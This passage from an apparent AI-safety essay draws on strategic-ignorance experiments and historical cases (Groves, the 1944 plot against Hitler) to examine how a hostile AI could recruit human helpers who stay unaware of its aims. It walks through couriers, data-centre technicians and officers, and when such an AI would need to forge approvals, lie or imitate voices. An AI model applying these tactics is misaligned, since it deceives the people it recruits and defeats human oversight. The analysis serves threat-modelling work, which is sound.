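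Such rules might be needed because many people don't ask, even when asking is free. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had people choose how much money they and a stranger would get. In the basic version, people could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

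In another version, participants could see that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but not what the stranger would get. Half the time, the stranger would get $1 if the participant took the $6, and $5 if the participant took the $5. The rest of the time, the stranger's payments were swapped, so taking the $6 was better for both of them. Participants could find out which was the case by clicking a button, but around 44% didn't. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, fewer than four in ten people chose the equal split.

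Only a few dozen people made this choice, but later experiments had similar results. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of people avoided information about how their choice affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when they were given the information.

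People who chose to look were also about seven points more generous than people who got the information without asking. So those who ask tend to be the ones who care most about the answer, and an employer who says nothing may keep mostly workers who are least bothered by what they are doing.

Some people skip the button because they are in a hurry or don't care, not to protect a good opinion of themselves. Zachary Grossman found in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014) that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to click to avoid the information. Many people will leave an awkward question unasked, but few will take action to avoid the answer. These experiments also involved only a few dollars, and a worker who might go to prison has a much stronger reason to ask.

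### When silence is enough

If people don't ask who wants a task done or why, a hostile AI has little need to lie to them, and training it never to lie wouldn't stop it from getting their help. Workers on RentAHuman already apply for errands without knowing either.

But keeping workers ignorant causes problems for their employer. Groves accepted slower calculations and irritated scientists. Wagner's middlemen hired arsonists who knew too little to tell what mattered about the target, then refused to pay the full fee because the job was clumsy. These employers would have had less reason to accept such problems if fully informing their workers had no downside.

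Groves and Russia kept their helpers ignorant mainly to prevent exposure rather than refusal. Groves feared spies, and Russia wanted to be able to deny involvement. The distinction would matter less to an AI that needed secrecy, because someone who reports the plan stops it at least as effectively as someone who turns down the job. In the previous section's calculation, most of the danger came from people who had heard the plan and said no, so such an AI would have the same reason to keep people ignorant.

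Silence works only while the job looks normal and nobody asks about it. After that, the AI has to tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie. How soon it reaches that point depends on the job.

| Helper | What he can see for himself | What he would have to be kept from knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | He is carrying a sealed parcel | What is inside, or what it is for |
| Data centre technician | He is installing or repairing computers | That the company hasn't approved the work, or what the computers will do |
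| Military officer | His troops are taking over a building | That the order is unlawful, and whom it serves |

A courier's job is to carry parcels without opening them, and he normally doesn't know why they are being sent. An AI that hires one therefore doesn't have to explain why it hasn't told him its purpose, and he has to remain unaware of it only for an afternoon. If he asks, the AI can refuse to answer and find another courier, though being able to lie would save it some trouble.

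The technician's work looks the same whether or not his company has approved it, but his job includes checking for approval, and he can consult records and ask colleagues who might know. If the AI says nothing, he has a request that nobody has authorised. The AI must then either forge the approval or hold a position with real authority to give it. If the company has put the AI in charge of the data centre, it can give him true instructions and hide only its aim. He may still notice over several months that the computers aren't doing what the company says they are.

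An officer who receives an order to surround a government building can't mistake it for routine work. He will want to know who gave the order and why, and he may have a legal duty to refuse. If the AI didn't tell him, the plan would probably fail at once, so unless he already shares the AI's aim, the AI would need to lie about the reason for the order or who gave it.

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 used both knowing and deceived helpers. After a bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters, the conspirators announced that he was dead and that disloyal Nazi leaders were trying to seize power. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, believed he was defending the government and sent his men to seal off the government district. He held a key position and would never have knowingly joined the plot.

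That evening the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, who had survived. Hitler reportedly asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, and he used the same troops to crush the coup. A voice on the telephone would be much weaker proof today, because an AI can imitate one. An officer who knew that might also disbelieve a genuine call.
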